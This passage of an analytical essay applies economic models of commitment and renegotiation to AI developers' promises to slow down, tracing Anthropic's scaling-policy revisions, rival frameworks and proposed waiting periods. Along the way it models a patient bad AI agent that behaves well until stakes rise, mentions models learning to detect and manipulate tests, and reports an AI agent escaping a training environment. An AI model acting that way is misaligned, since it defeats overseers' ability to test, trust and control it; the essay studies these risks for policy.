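Dewatripont and Maskin (1990), in *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information*, make the same objection. They compare the underlying problem to an exam that a teacher sets for Tuesday so that her pupils will study on Monday. By Tuesday they have studied, and everybody would rather cancel the exam. Watson (2021), in *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts*, leaves payments to third parties out of his framework because the people who promised them would later agree to cancel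 them.

Renegotiation can fail when one side knows something the other doesn't. In Dewatripont's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties* (1988), a firm signs a contract with its workers to keep a competitor out of the market. If the firm and the workers know the same things, they abandon the contract as soon as the competitor enters, so it doesn't deter entry. Private information can prevent them from agreeing on a change, and the contract then deters the competitor. But private information does little to prevent a jump in stakes, because good and bad agents would both accept one.

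Two remedies are more promising. Schelling suggests betting with many people, so that reaching them all becomes expensive. If it costs 0.1 to find and settle with each holder of the penalty, more than 50 holders are enough to protect plan A on its first day. The other remedy is an outsider whose business depends on never granting a release. Schelling imagined institutions with such a reputation, and Dewatripont and Maskin expect a market for incorruptible third parties where the need is great enough. Such an outsider refuses 5 today because accepting it would lose him future clients. Signs that a penalty is failing include waivers, amended terms, and one person buying up the other holders' claims.

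### Law

The principal and the agent can't cancel a law by paying one person. Schelling observes that American negotiators can hold firm when a law limits what they can offer and Congress won't meet in time to change it. A law therefore binds the principal only if changing it takes longer than the temptation lasts. In the example with the rival, the temptation runs from month nine to about month 28. If amending the law takes a year and the principal starts lobbying in month nine, she is free to jump in month 21, when she gains most from it. She could also foresee the temptation and start lobbying on the first day.

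A law can also remove the situation in which the principal would give in. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, describe a government that doesn't want houses on a flood plain and would prefer not to pay for dams. People know that it will build the dams once the houses are there, so they build the houses. The government can't convince people that it will refuse to protect them, but it can ban the houses. Similarly, a firm that requires two signatures on every large payment no longer has a job in which one new employee could steal a large sum.

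Laws often fail without being repealed. Officials grant exemptions, extend deadlines, or stop inspecting, and these actions usually leave a public trace before the stakes rise.

### Limits on what the principal is able to do

Dewatripont and Maskin describe a lender who can't tell good projects from bad ones. Each project needs a dollar in the first year. A good one pays back more than a dollar at the end of that year. A bad one pays nothing then, but returns, say, $1.50 a year later if the lender puts in a second dollar. The bad project loses 50 cents overall. But once the first dollar is spent, a second dollar brings back $1.50, so the lender puts it in. People with bad projects know this, so they apply.

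A lender with no money left after the first loan can't give in and lend more, which keeps bad applicants away. They could try another lender, but one who hasn't followed the project from the start knows less about it and is less likely to fund it. Dewatripont and Maskin offer this as a reason why centrally planned economies, where one lender has plenty of money, tend to keep unprofitable firms alive. The drawback is that small lenders also turn away good projects that take two years to pay off.

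A principal can't jump to high stakes that require something she doesn't yet have. An AI developer that has built no connection between its system and its live servers can't give the system access to them tomorrow. The agent can believe this without trusting her character, but he does need to know what she has built. The limit fails if she can buy the missing capacity quickly, or if she builds it early and leaves it idle. Orders, hiring and construction that run ahead of the schedule are warning signs.

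She can also limit what she knows. Dewatripont and Maskin show that people may do better by choosing not to observe something that would later tempt them to renegotiate. A manager who receives trial reports only twice a year can't promote anybody because of one good month. But she also finds out about thefts later, so this suits only trials in which a betrayal does little damage.

### Rules against discretion

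Kydland and Prescott give the general argument for accepting such limits. Under *discretion*, a policymaker chooses at every date whatever is best from then on, assuming that she will keep choosing this way. Under a *rule*, she fixes the plan in advance. Discretion does worse when people's earlier behaviour depends on what they expect her to do later. By the time she decides, that behaviour is in the past, so she ignores her influence on it. For example, once an invention exists, it is best to let everyone copy it, but people who expect this have less reason to invent. Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem arises even though the policymaker considers the whole future each time.

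In their two-period example, discretion does harm only if people's early behaviour responds to the later decision and the policymaker cares about that behaviour. If either condition doesn't hold, she doesn't need to make a promise. The first doesn't hold for Rauch and Watson's incompetent supplier, who can't choose when to fail.

A rule may stop the principal from using what she learns. If outsiders can check the news, she can make the rule depend on it. News that only she can see is harder to deal with. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) studies this problem for somebody who will sometimes have a good reason to spend more this year, but who will always be tempted to spend more than she should. This person decides in advance which choices to leave open to her later self.

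They find that she should set a minimum level of savings. Some spending is so high that no reason could justify it, so she loses nothing by ruling it out, and she does better still if she sets the minimum somewhat higher than that requires. Above the minimum she should choose freely, as long as strong reasons to spend don't become rare too abruptly. The minimum should be higher when the temptation is stronger. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected two of the results and showed that the best arrangement can include a penalty that simply wastes money.

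### When a minimum waiting time is best

A minimum waiting time is the same kind of rule. The following example is simpler than Amador and colleagues' model, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the evidence from a trial will justify full stakes at some date between month 6 and month 18, with every date equally likely. Only the principal sees the evidence, and she always wants to move b months before that date. Her loss is the square of the number of months by which she misses it.

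- With free choice, she is always b months early and loses b².
- With a fixed date, the best choice is month 12. Her average loss is then 12, whatever b is.
- With a minimum wait of m months, she moves at m whenever she would have liked to move sooner. This happens when the right date lies between 6 and m + b. The best m is the average of those dates, so m = (6 + m + b)/2, which gives m = 6 + b. If the right date is later than m + b, she still moves b months early.

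If L is the length of the period in which the right date can fall, here 12 months, her average loss under the best minimum is

b² − 4b³/(3L).

This loss is lower than the loss from free choice whenever b is above zero, and lower than the loss from a fixed date whenever b is below L/2.

| Months too early (b) | Loss with free choice | Loss with a fixed date | Best minimum wait | Loss with that minimum |
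|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 7 months | 0.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 12 | 9 months | 6.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 12 | 11 months | 11.1 |
| 6 | 36 | 12 | 12 months | 12.0 |

A minimum wait is the best of the three when the principal is somewhat too hasty but still has a lot to learn. If her haste is at least half as long as the period in which the right date could fall, she should fix the date. If moving too early does more harm than moving too late, the minimum wait should be longer than the one in the table.

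A published minimum also gives a bad agent a date to wait for, so it must be long enough that he would rather betray at once. Suppose the stakes stay at α for T months and then go straight to 1. He betrays at the start if

xα ≥ α(1 − e^(−rT))/r + x × e^(−rT).

With r = 0.1 and x = 20, the wait has to last at least 11 months at half stakes, 19.5 months at quarter stakes, and 29 months at a tenth. The nine-month minimum in the table would be too short at half stakes. The principal would have to extend it to 11 months or raise the stakes during the wait to about 0.58, which means he would lose more by waiting.

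### Learning that the agent is safe, or only wanting to go on

A principal may want to speed up because of outside pressure, though she will usually say that the agent has earned it. In the earlier example with a rival, when 70% of agents are good, she prefers full trust only because she might be overtaken, and her opinion of the agent is the same with or without that threat. If she would no longer want to speed up once the rival or the deadline disappeared, her reason has nothing to do with the agent.

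If she does cite evidence, its strength depends on how likely it would be from a bad agent who was waiting to betray her. Suppose half of all agents are good, and a good one passes a review 98% of the time. If bad agents pass half the time, a pass raises the chance that this agent is good from 50% to 66%. If they pass 95% of the time because they are waiting, a pass raises it only to 51%.

Another month without a betrayal may be evidence of trustworthiness, but it is usually a poor reason to speed up. The scheduled increases in stakes already account for such months, so a principal who speeds up because of one counts it twice.

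Better detection is a sounder reason to speed up the schedule, because a bad agent can't fake it by behaving well. In the small model of hidden betrayal, doubling the detection rate halved the wait before full stakes. An outsider could measure the rate by planting fake thefts and counting how many the firm catches. The manager could then include a faster schedule in her original promise that takes effect only if the outsider confirms the higher rate.

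### A checklist for promises

These questions apply to any promise to go slowly, such as a firm's promise to keep new employees away from its largest accounts for a year unless the head of personnel agrees to an exception.

1. Who can change it? Include anyone who can dismiss or overrule the person in charge. Here that means the head of personnel and the managing director who appoints her.
2. What would the change cost them? Compare the cost with the gain at the most tempting date, and leave out any penalty that somebody could waive. An exception here costs one conversation.
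3. Who would notice, and how soon? The people who matter most are the agents who are deciding whether to wait. Colleagues would see an early promotion, but job applicants would hear of it only if the firm published its exceptions.
4. Who gains from the change? If everyone whose consent is needed would gain, expect it to happen. The manager and the employee both gain from an exception here, and the head of personnel loses nothing by agreeing.
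5. What evidence permits a faster pace? The promise should name it in advance, an outsider should be able to check it, and a bad agent who is waiting should be unlikely to produce it. The firm names none, so a good impression will do.

A dishonest employee who went through this list would expect an exception within the year, and he would behave well until he got it.

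## Read an AI developer's own promise to go slowly

In 2023 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised to pause the development of more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Anthropic has published all nine versions of the policy so far, with notes on what changed, so outsiders can follow how the promise weakened and apply the checklist at each stage.

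### Where the trust game fits a developer

Like the manager, an AI developer finds it harder to justify caution the longer its system behaves well. This comparison is an inference from economists' models of rising stakes, which weren't about AI developers.

But most of the pressure to jump comes from customers, investors and rivals. A developer may want to jump even if its system hasn't proved itself, whereas the manager in plan A wants to jump because the employee has. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI, and that it won't slow down alone. The earlier example with a 5% monthly threat from a rival therefore describes a developer better than plan A does.

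A developer may also replace a system before its record provides much evidence. When announcing the new policy, Anthropic (2026) said that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available by the time the studies finish. If a developer released a new model every six months and restarted the running example's schedule that needs no promise each time, the stakes would never exceed 0.34. The developer could instead let each model start at the stakes its predecessor had reached, but that makes sense only if similar training produces similar motives.

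Replacement changes the system's incentives too. Suppose a system expects its developer to replace it after six months on average, and doesn't care what happens afterwards. In the running example, this has the same effect as raising the discount rate from 10% to about 27% a month. Bad types then betray sooner, but the cutoff between good and bad types falls from x = 10 to 3.75, so more systems are bad types. A system may not mind being replaced if it expects its successor to share its aims.

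The trust game also assumes that the agent knows the schedule and plans around it. If an AI system misbehaves only because it misunderstands a task or has learned a bad habit, much like Rauch and Watson's incompetent supplier, the developer could widen the system's autonomy as fast as the evidence allowed. But it would be risky to assume this. In version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company expects to keep showing that its models won't sabotage its work, but offers no guarantee, because the models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. A system could also learn the schedule easily, since developers publish their frameworks.

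Finally, much of the policy concerns people who might misuse Anthropic's models to make chemical or biological weapons, or might steal the models. Anthropic also named levels of capability and the safeguards each one called for, rather than setting a timetable for raising autonomy. So we can't use the trust game to work out how fast Anthropic should go. The game is more useful for asking whether a company will keep such a promise once doing so becomes expensive.

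### The promise and its exit

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels". It promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place before its models reached the matching level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, quotes the company's description of the policy as a public promise to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until it had adequate safeguards.

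The promise included an exception from the start, though at first a narrow one. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception. It might now lower its own safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It said it would also press the US government to act.

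This change deserved more attention than it got. Reckless actors on the verge of ending civilization are rare, but competitive industries normally include a rival with weaker safeguards. From then on, the exit covered the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic left it out of its list of the most notable changes in that version. Anyone who applied the checklist in October 2024 would have had good reason to doubt the promise, 16 months before Anthropic withdrew it.

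| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promise to pause if safeguards lag, with an exit for extreme emergencies |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Wider exit; first threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | More thresholds; no more promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Third-level security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
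| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; public goals and risk reports instead |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a note that Anthropic is still free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Company trustees can request outside review of risk reports |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research; fewer employees see the full risk reports |

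Some of these changes made the policy stricter, and Anthropic gave reasons for the ones that loosened it. In its log of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that it finished one round of tests three days late in the first year. It then doubled the time between rounds, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed tests. The exemption for insiders took effect the same month Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards. The company argued that the dangers at this level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. Both reasons are plausible, but in each case the company relaxed a requirement after finding it hard to meet or unnecessary.

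### What replaced the pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group consists mostly of safeguards it already had and work it had already planned. The second group now includes protection against theft of its models by the most capable states. Anthropic says of the recommendations in this group that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

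In place of the pause, the company publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a list of safety goals on which it grades itself, and a *Risk Report* every three to six months. In these reports it must estimate the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trustees own no shares in Anthropic and appoint some of its directors.

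Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that passes its threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
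- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise applies when a rival with weak or unknown safeguards is close behind. A developer is most tempted to hurry in that situation, and Anthropic had it in mind when it rewrote the policy.

On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model did not pass the existing threshold for AI research, but that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had passed it. A model would pass if it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and Anthropic would then have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Williams and Freund point out that version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only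 the higher one, at which AI doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic still published a report on the sabotage risk from its newest model, as it had earlier promised to do for models of that strength.

### The reasons for dropping it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, explained his reasons in a long post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), on the day the rewrite appeared. He says that he had pushed for the change since February 2025 and that the views are his own.

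Karnofsky's first reason is that Anthropic could not realistically put the later safeguards in place in time. Its leadership thought its models had a reasonable chance of passing the highest thresholds within two years, and the old policy seemed to require protection against state-backed thieves by then. He saw no way to achieve this except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by putting so much into security that development slowed just as badly.

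He also thinks a lone pause would do little good, because some companies close behind would treat it as an opportunity. There may also be a long "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer show that its models are safe but can't persuade anyone else that they are dangerous. Anthropic activated its third-level safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that stopped at that point would look alarmist and help its competitors raise money.

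Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *TIME* a shorter version. He said, as Futurism reported, that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training, and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Whether he is right depends mostly on what rivals would do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Kaplan and Karnofsky are confident that Anthropic's rivals would carry on. They are well placed to judge, but they work for the company that gains if they are right.

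Karnofsky's most interesting argument is about honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model had passed one of the highest thresholds, it might have had to stop work. He describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models fell short or that the safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. A developer that sets a severe penalty for passing a threshold, and also judges whether it has passed, has a reason to avoid finding out. The trust game leaves this problem out because its principal gains nothing by deceiving herself about the agent.

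Letting somebody else decide could also solve that problem. Karnofsky is wary of this for now, because few outsiders have both the expertise and the independence, and a developer would find it hard to answer an unfair reviewer without revealing secrets. The current policy requires outside review only for reports that cover highly capable models and leave out important information, or when the trustees ask for it.

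He doesn't rule out a lone pause. He says he has a private document on when one would be right, but has little confidence that anyone could write those conditions into a policy in advance. This is a fair objection to a rigid rule, but it doesn't show that complete freedom is better. In the earlier example, the principal couldn't name the right date in advance either, but a minimum waiting time still did better than free choice when she was too hasty. Williams and Freund suggest modest rules of this kind, such as minimum staffing for the safety goals, or board approval before the company deploys any model above a certain capability level.

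Their assessment was negative at first and became more positive as they studied the policy. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while admitting to high risk in a report and going ahead anyway will not have the same effect. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Eleven others had adopted similar frameworks, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. They note that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges whether it has met them, and they think it campaigns less for regulation than its argument about rivals implies it should.

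On the other hand, they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If it had kept the promise and used the exit, it would have had a reason to play down the danger its own models added. They prefer a company that admits what it won't do, and they value the risk reports, especially those on models the public can't yet use. They leave open whether the change will do more good than harm, because that depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond.

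### The threshold arrives

Under version 3.4, Anthropic passes its threshold only if AI is dramatically speeding up AI research. One way to pass is to have models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" twice the normal rate of progress, with automation as a plausible main cause. Anthropic revised this definition in April and July 2026. The July revision specified that the threshold is not passed if AI only makes up for a slowdown from other causes.

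*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on what its current models had done. In a document dated November 9, it had said that its newest released model didn't meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the decision in the prospectus concerned the overall pace of research.

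Outsiders have little information for judging this decision. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report and calculated that its figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had passed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against that view. The November decision depends on forecasts, and Anthropic has kept some of them private because, it says, they could help other developers speed up. Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

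Meeting the threshold requires Anthropic to carry out the plans it listed for this point, but not to stop. Those plans include ambitious security research, keeping and analysing records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of its models' motives, and risk reports on the results. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". At the end of November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, but no rule in the policy would have produced a delay of that length.

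The two remaining promises to delay probably don't apply. They would apply only if Anthropic had clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model, or strong evidence that every such rival is managing the risk well. It is unlikely to have either, because several companies are closely matched and each keeps its best models private. Karnofsky expected little from these promises, since a company can rarely know how good its competitors' safeguards are. He saw them as a signal of Anthropic's intentions and thought their benefits and drawbacks were both small.

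Still, the declaration is some evidence for Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Nine months after Anthropic removed the severe penalty, it said it had met the threshold, in a close case based largely on expectations. The old policy would have called for safeguards on a model able to speed up research this dramatically, and Karnofsky thought only a pause, or something like it, could deliver them in time. The definitions have changed since, so we can't be sure the old rule would have applied, but Anthropic would have had much more reason to wait for better data. It also had another reason to be candid, since a company selling shares can get into legal trouble if it hides important risks from investors.

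### The November statement

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's public share offering, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and employees "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pause promise and accused the company of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. The signers range from people who want AI development to stop to people who want it to go as fast as possible. They include Oliver Hart, who shared a Nobel Prize in economics for his work on contracts.

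Anthropic did weaken its pledges, as critics charge, and Karnofsky had already accepted the main point in February. He replies that people should judge the new policy on its merits and not treat every loosening as dishonourable. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

"Quietly" fits the October 2024 footnote much better than the February change, which Anthropic announced and explained on its website, alongside a long post by Karnofsky.

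The offering suggests that the change did little to put investors off Anthropic. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter, that it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest public offering ever. The statement had more than 1,000 signatures by then. Investors may have had many other reasons to buy, but the result should discourage anyone who hoped that dropping a safety promise would make it much harder to raise capital.

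### Broken, corrected or never binding

Anthropic first changed the policy through the procedure that the policy allowed, so it did not break the promise in the ordinary sense. That would have meant passing a threshold without the required safeguards and carrying on under the old policy, and there is no public evidence that it did so.

The promise did bind the company for a while. Karnofsky says the policy led Anthropic to protect its models better against *jailbreaks* (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have. Teams with other priorities had to cooperate because the company had publicly named the goal. The pressure he felt over the higher thresholds also shows that people inside the company took the consequences seriously, because it wouldn't have distorted anyone's judgment if nobody had expected to keep the promise.

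But the promise bound Anthropic only where it was easy enough to keep. The company said the third level of safeguards was achievable "at reasonable costs", but it replaced the rest of the plan as the more demanding levels came closer. In the terms of the trust game, this is renegotiation, and the company mostly renegotiated with itself. Karnofsky objects to the suggestion that Anthropic can revise the policy at any time, because this revision took him a year of hard work. That work does slow revision, but the leadership expected to reach the more demanding levels within about two years, so a year's delay wasn't long enough to keep the promise in place until it mattered.

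The change was an honest correction about the company's future plans, because readers now know that it doesn't promise to stop alone. It is harder to call the earlier period honest. Karnofsky says he never saw the idea as a way to get responsible companies to slow down alone, and that the old policy suggested this too strongly. Anthropic let that impression stand for more than two years, while people decided whether to work for it, invest in it or trust it on regulation. Some of them have a fair complaint even if the new policy is better.

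An AI system that planned ahead and had read the current policy would know that Anthropic has made no promise to hold back when rivals are close, so it would have some reason to behave well and wait. This is speculation about a system that may not exist, but a developer should want its framework to work against such a system too.

### If a rival moves first

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own safety frameworks, and each has dealt with competitors differently. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened, judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

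Google DeepMind was less specific. The company described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and said that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. DeepMind has since published a newer version, and OpenAI may change its text too, so anyone relying on either clause should check the latest wording.

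According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy was to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if rivals had weaker ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. It no longer needs an escape clause for when a rival moves first, because it hasn't promised to wait in that case.

Two questions on the checklist have much the same answer for all three companies. A company that changed its framework would face criticism and lose some trust, but the framework contains no fixed penalty. Customers and investors who want better models soon would benefit, at least in the short run. This table covers the other questions.

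| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What if a rival moves first? | No promise to delay unless Anthropic leads clearly or its rivals are demonstrably safe | May lower safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's | May not adopt some measures |
| Who can change the policy? | The board, after consulting the trustees | Company leadership, with board oversight | The company |
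| Who would notice, and how soon? | The public, by the day a new version takes effect | The public, when OpenAI announces that it is lowering safeguards | Perhaps only staff, since the clause requires no announcement |
| What evidence permits going ahead? | A risk report in which Anthropic argues that benefits justify the risks | OpenAI's own finding that safeguards are sufficient, or that a rival has changed the risk | Google DeepMind's own finding that safeguards are adequate |

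Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting Anthropic's founders and employees, who own much of the company, jointly overrule its trustees. The trustees otherwise look like the strongest check in the table.

OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three as written. Outsiders can check compliance by comparing OpenAI's safeguards with the rival's and seeing whether OpenAI made an announcement. The clause's weak point is that OpenAI itself judges whether lowering its safeguards adds little to the overall risk, and it does so when a competitor has just released a product and its own is waiting to be released.

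## Judge rules that hold several AI developers at once

An AI developer that says it has to hurry because of its rivals should have less reason to hurry if a rule slows them too, even without stopping them. This table compares the earlier example, in which a rival had a 5% monthly chance of overtaking the principal, with smaller threats.

| Monthly chance of being overtaken | Month in which a jump starts to pay | Largest gain from a jump |
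|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 1.4 |
| 2.5% | 13 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 19 | 0.2 |
| 0% | never | none |

If a common rule brings the threat down to 1% a month, a penalty slightly above 0.2 keeps the principal on the slow schedule. At 5% a month, the penalty has to be about 1.5. An imperfect rule with a modest penalty can therefore work, provided it slows the rivals. To judge a rule, we need to know what it delays, whom it binds, who can lift it and what the penalty is for breaking it.

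### Delays by a single company

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out a plan for legislation and two steps that Anthropic was taking alone. The first was to delay its next model's *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the company's reasons, which were to gain time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) adds that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

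The second step is a 14-day wait after training any model that advances the frontier. During that time, Anthropic won't use the model in research meant to make future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, and it assumes that the training run starts six weeks late while the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the postponement. The effect is probably small because researchers keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the late run benefits from those improvements.

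Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the estimate, since six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still make almost no difference to when dangerous AI arrives.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect, despite sounding smaller, because it applies to every new model. If Anthropic kept it in place throughout the period when AI takes over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks.

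These steps bind only Anthropic, which can lift either of them at any time. It would lose some trust if anyone found out about a breach. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would bring out a whistleblower. That is a fair reply if Anthropic is lying about the delay, but employees would have nothing to expose if the delay is real and also convenient.

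OpenAI has also slowed down alone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment. OpenAI said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

### A longer wait for everyone

Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait much longer. A company that trained a model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could extend the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which each model builds its successor without people directing or understanding the work.

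*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would arrive under such a rule. This table combines the paper's results with Lifland's.

| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
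|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The delays don't simply add up from one model to the next, because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. These figures all come from versions of the same model and are highly uncertain, so their agreement is weak confirmation.

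Gould and Bostock point out that four months is far less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped to gain when he wrote *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). If their figures scale linearly, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months after every model. The agency's power to lengthen the wait may therefore matter more than the number of days set in the bill.

Even a 90-day wait is too short by itself to expose a patient bad agent. Under the earlier condition for a minimum waiting time, again with r = 0.1 a month and x = 20, the agent betrays at once only if the stakes during the wait are at least 98% of their full level for a 14-day wait, 90% for 60 days and 85% for 90 days. At lower stakes he behaves until the wait is over. So if an AI system planned this way, the wait would be useful only for the tests that people could run on it in the meantime.

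The most likely loophole in the rule is the phrase "significantly greater". A company could train a series of slightly better models, none of them a big enough advance to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the wait covers every incremental improvement and starts in January 2027, which Lifland calls generous.

Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model's release, or its training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Lifland agrees but expects unavoidable disputes over what counts as unacceptable. The AI Futures Project would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would not require anyone to decide whether a particular model is safe.

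Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Amodei recommends the longer wait for everybody but won't adopt it alone. He calculates that if the point of no return is six model generations away, waiting 14 days for each delays it by at most 84 days. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do.

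The usual argument against stopping alone is that it gives the lead to a worse developer. One reader of StanislavKrym's post offered illustrative numbers: if things go well 80% of the time with Anthropic in front and 60% of the time with anybody else in front, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. This argument depends on Anthropic really being the safer company. The modelled delays fit it fairly well. A company that is a few months ahead can keep its lead after a 14-day wait, which delays it by 37 days, but a 60-day wait would delay it by about four months and probably lose it the lead. A rule that binds several developers at once is meant to remove this difficulty.

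### A limit on the models themselves

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin explains that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improve. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

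Linking the pace to monitoring is a good idea, since better detection is a sound reason to speed up. But OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that went past it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is too harsh on the idea, since a limit that moves can still bind, but it is fair about the present, because no such limit binds anybody today.

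OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A perplexity of 8 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain for the model as choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. *Pretraining loss* is the logarithm of the same number. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in November. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he accepts that publishing them gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

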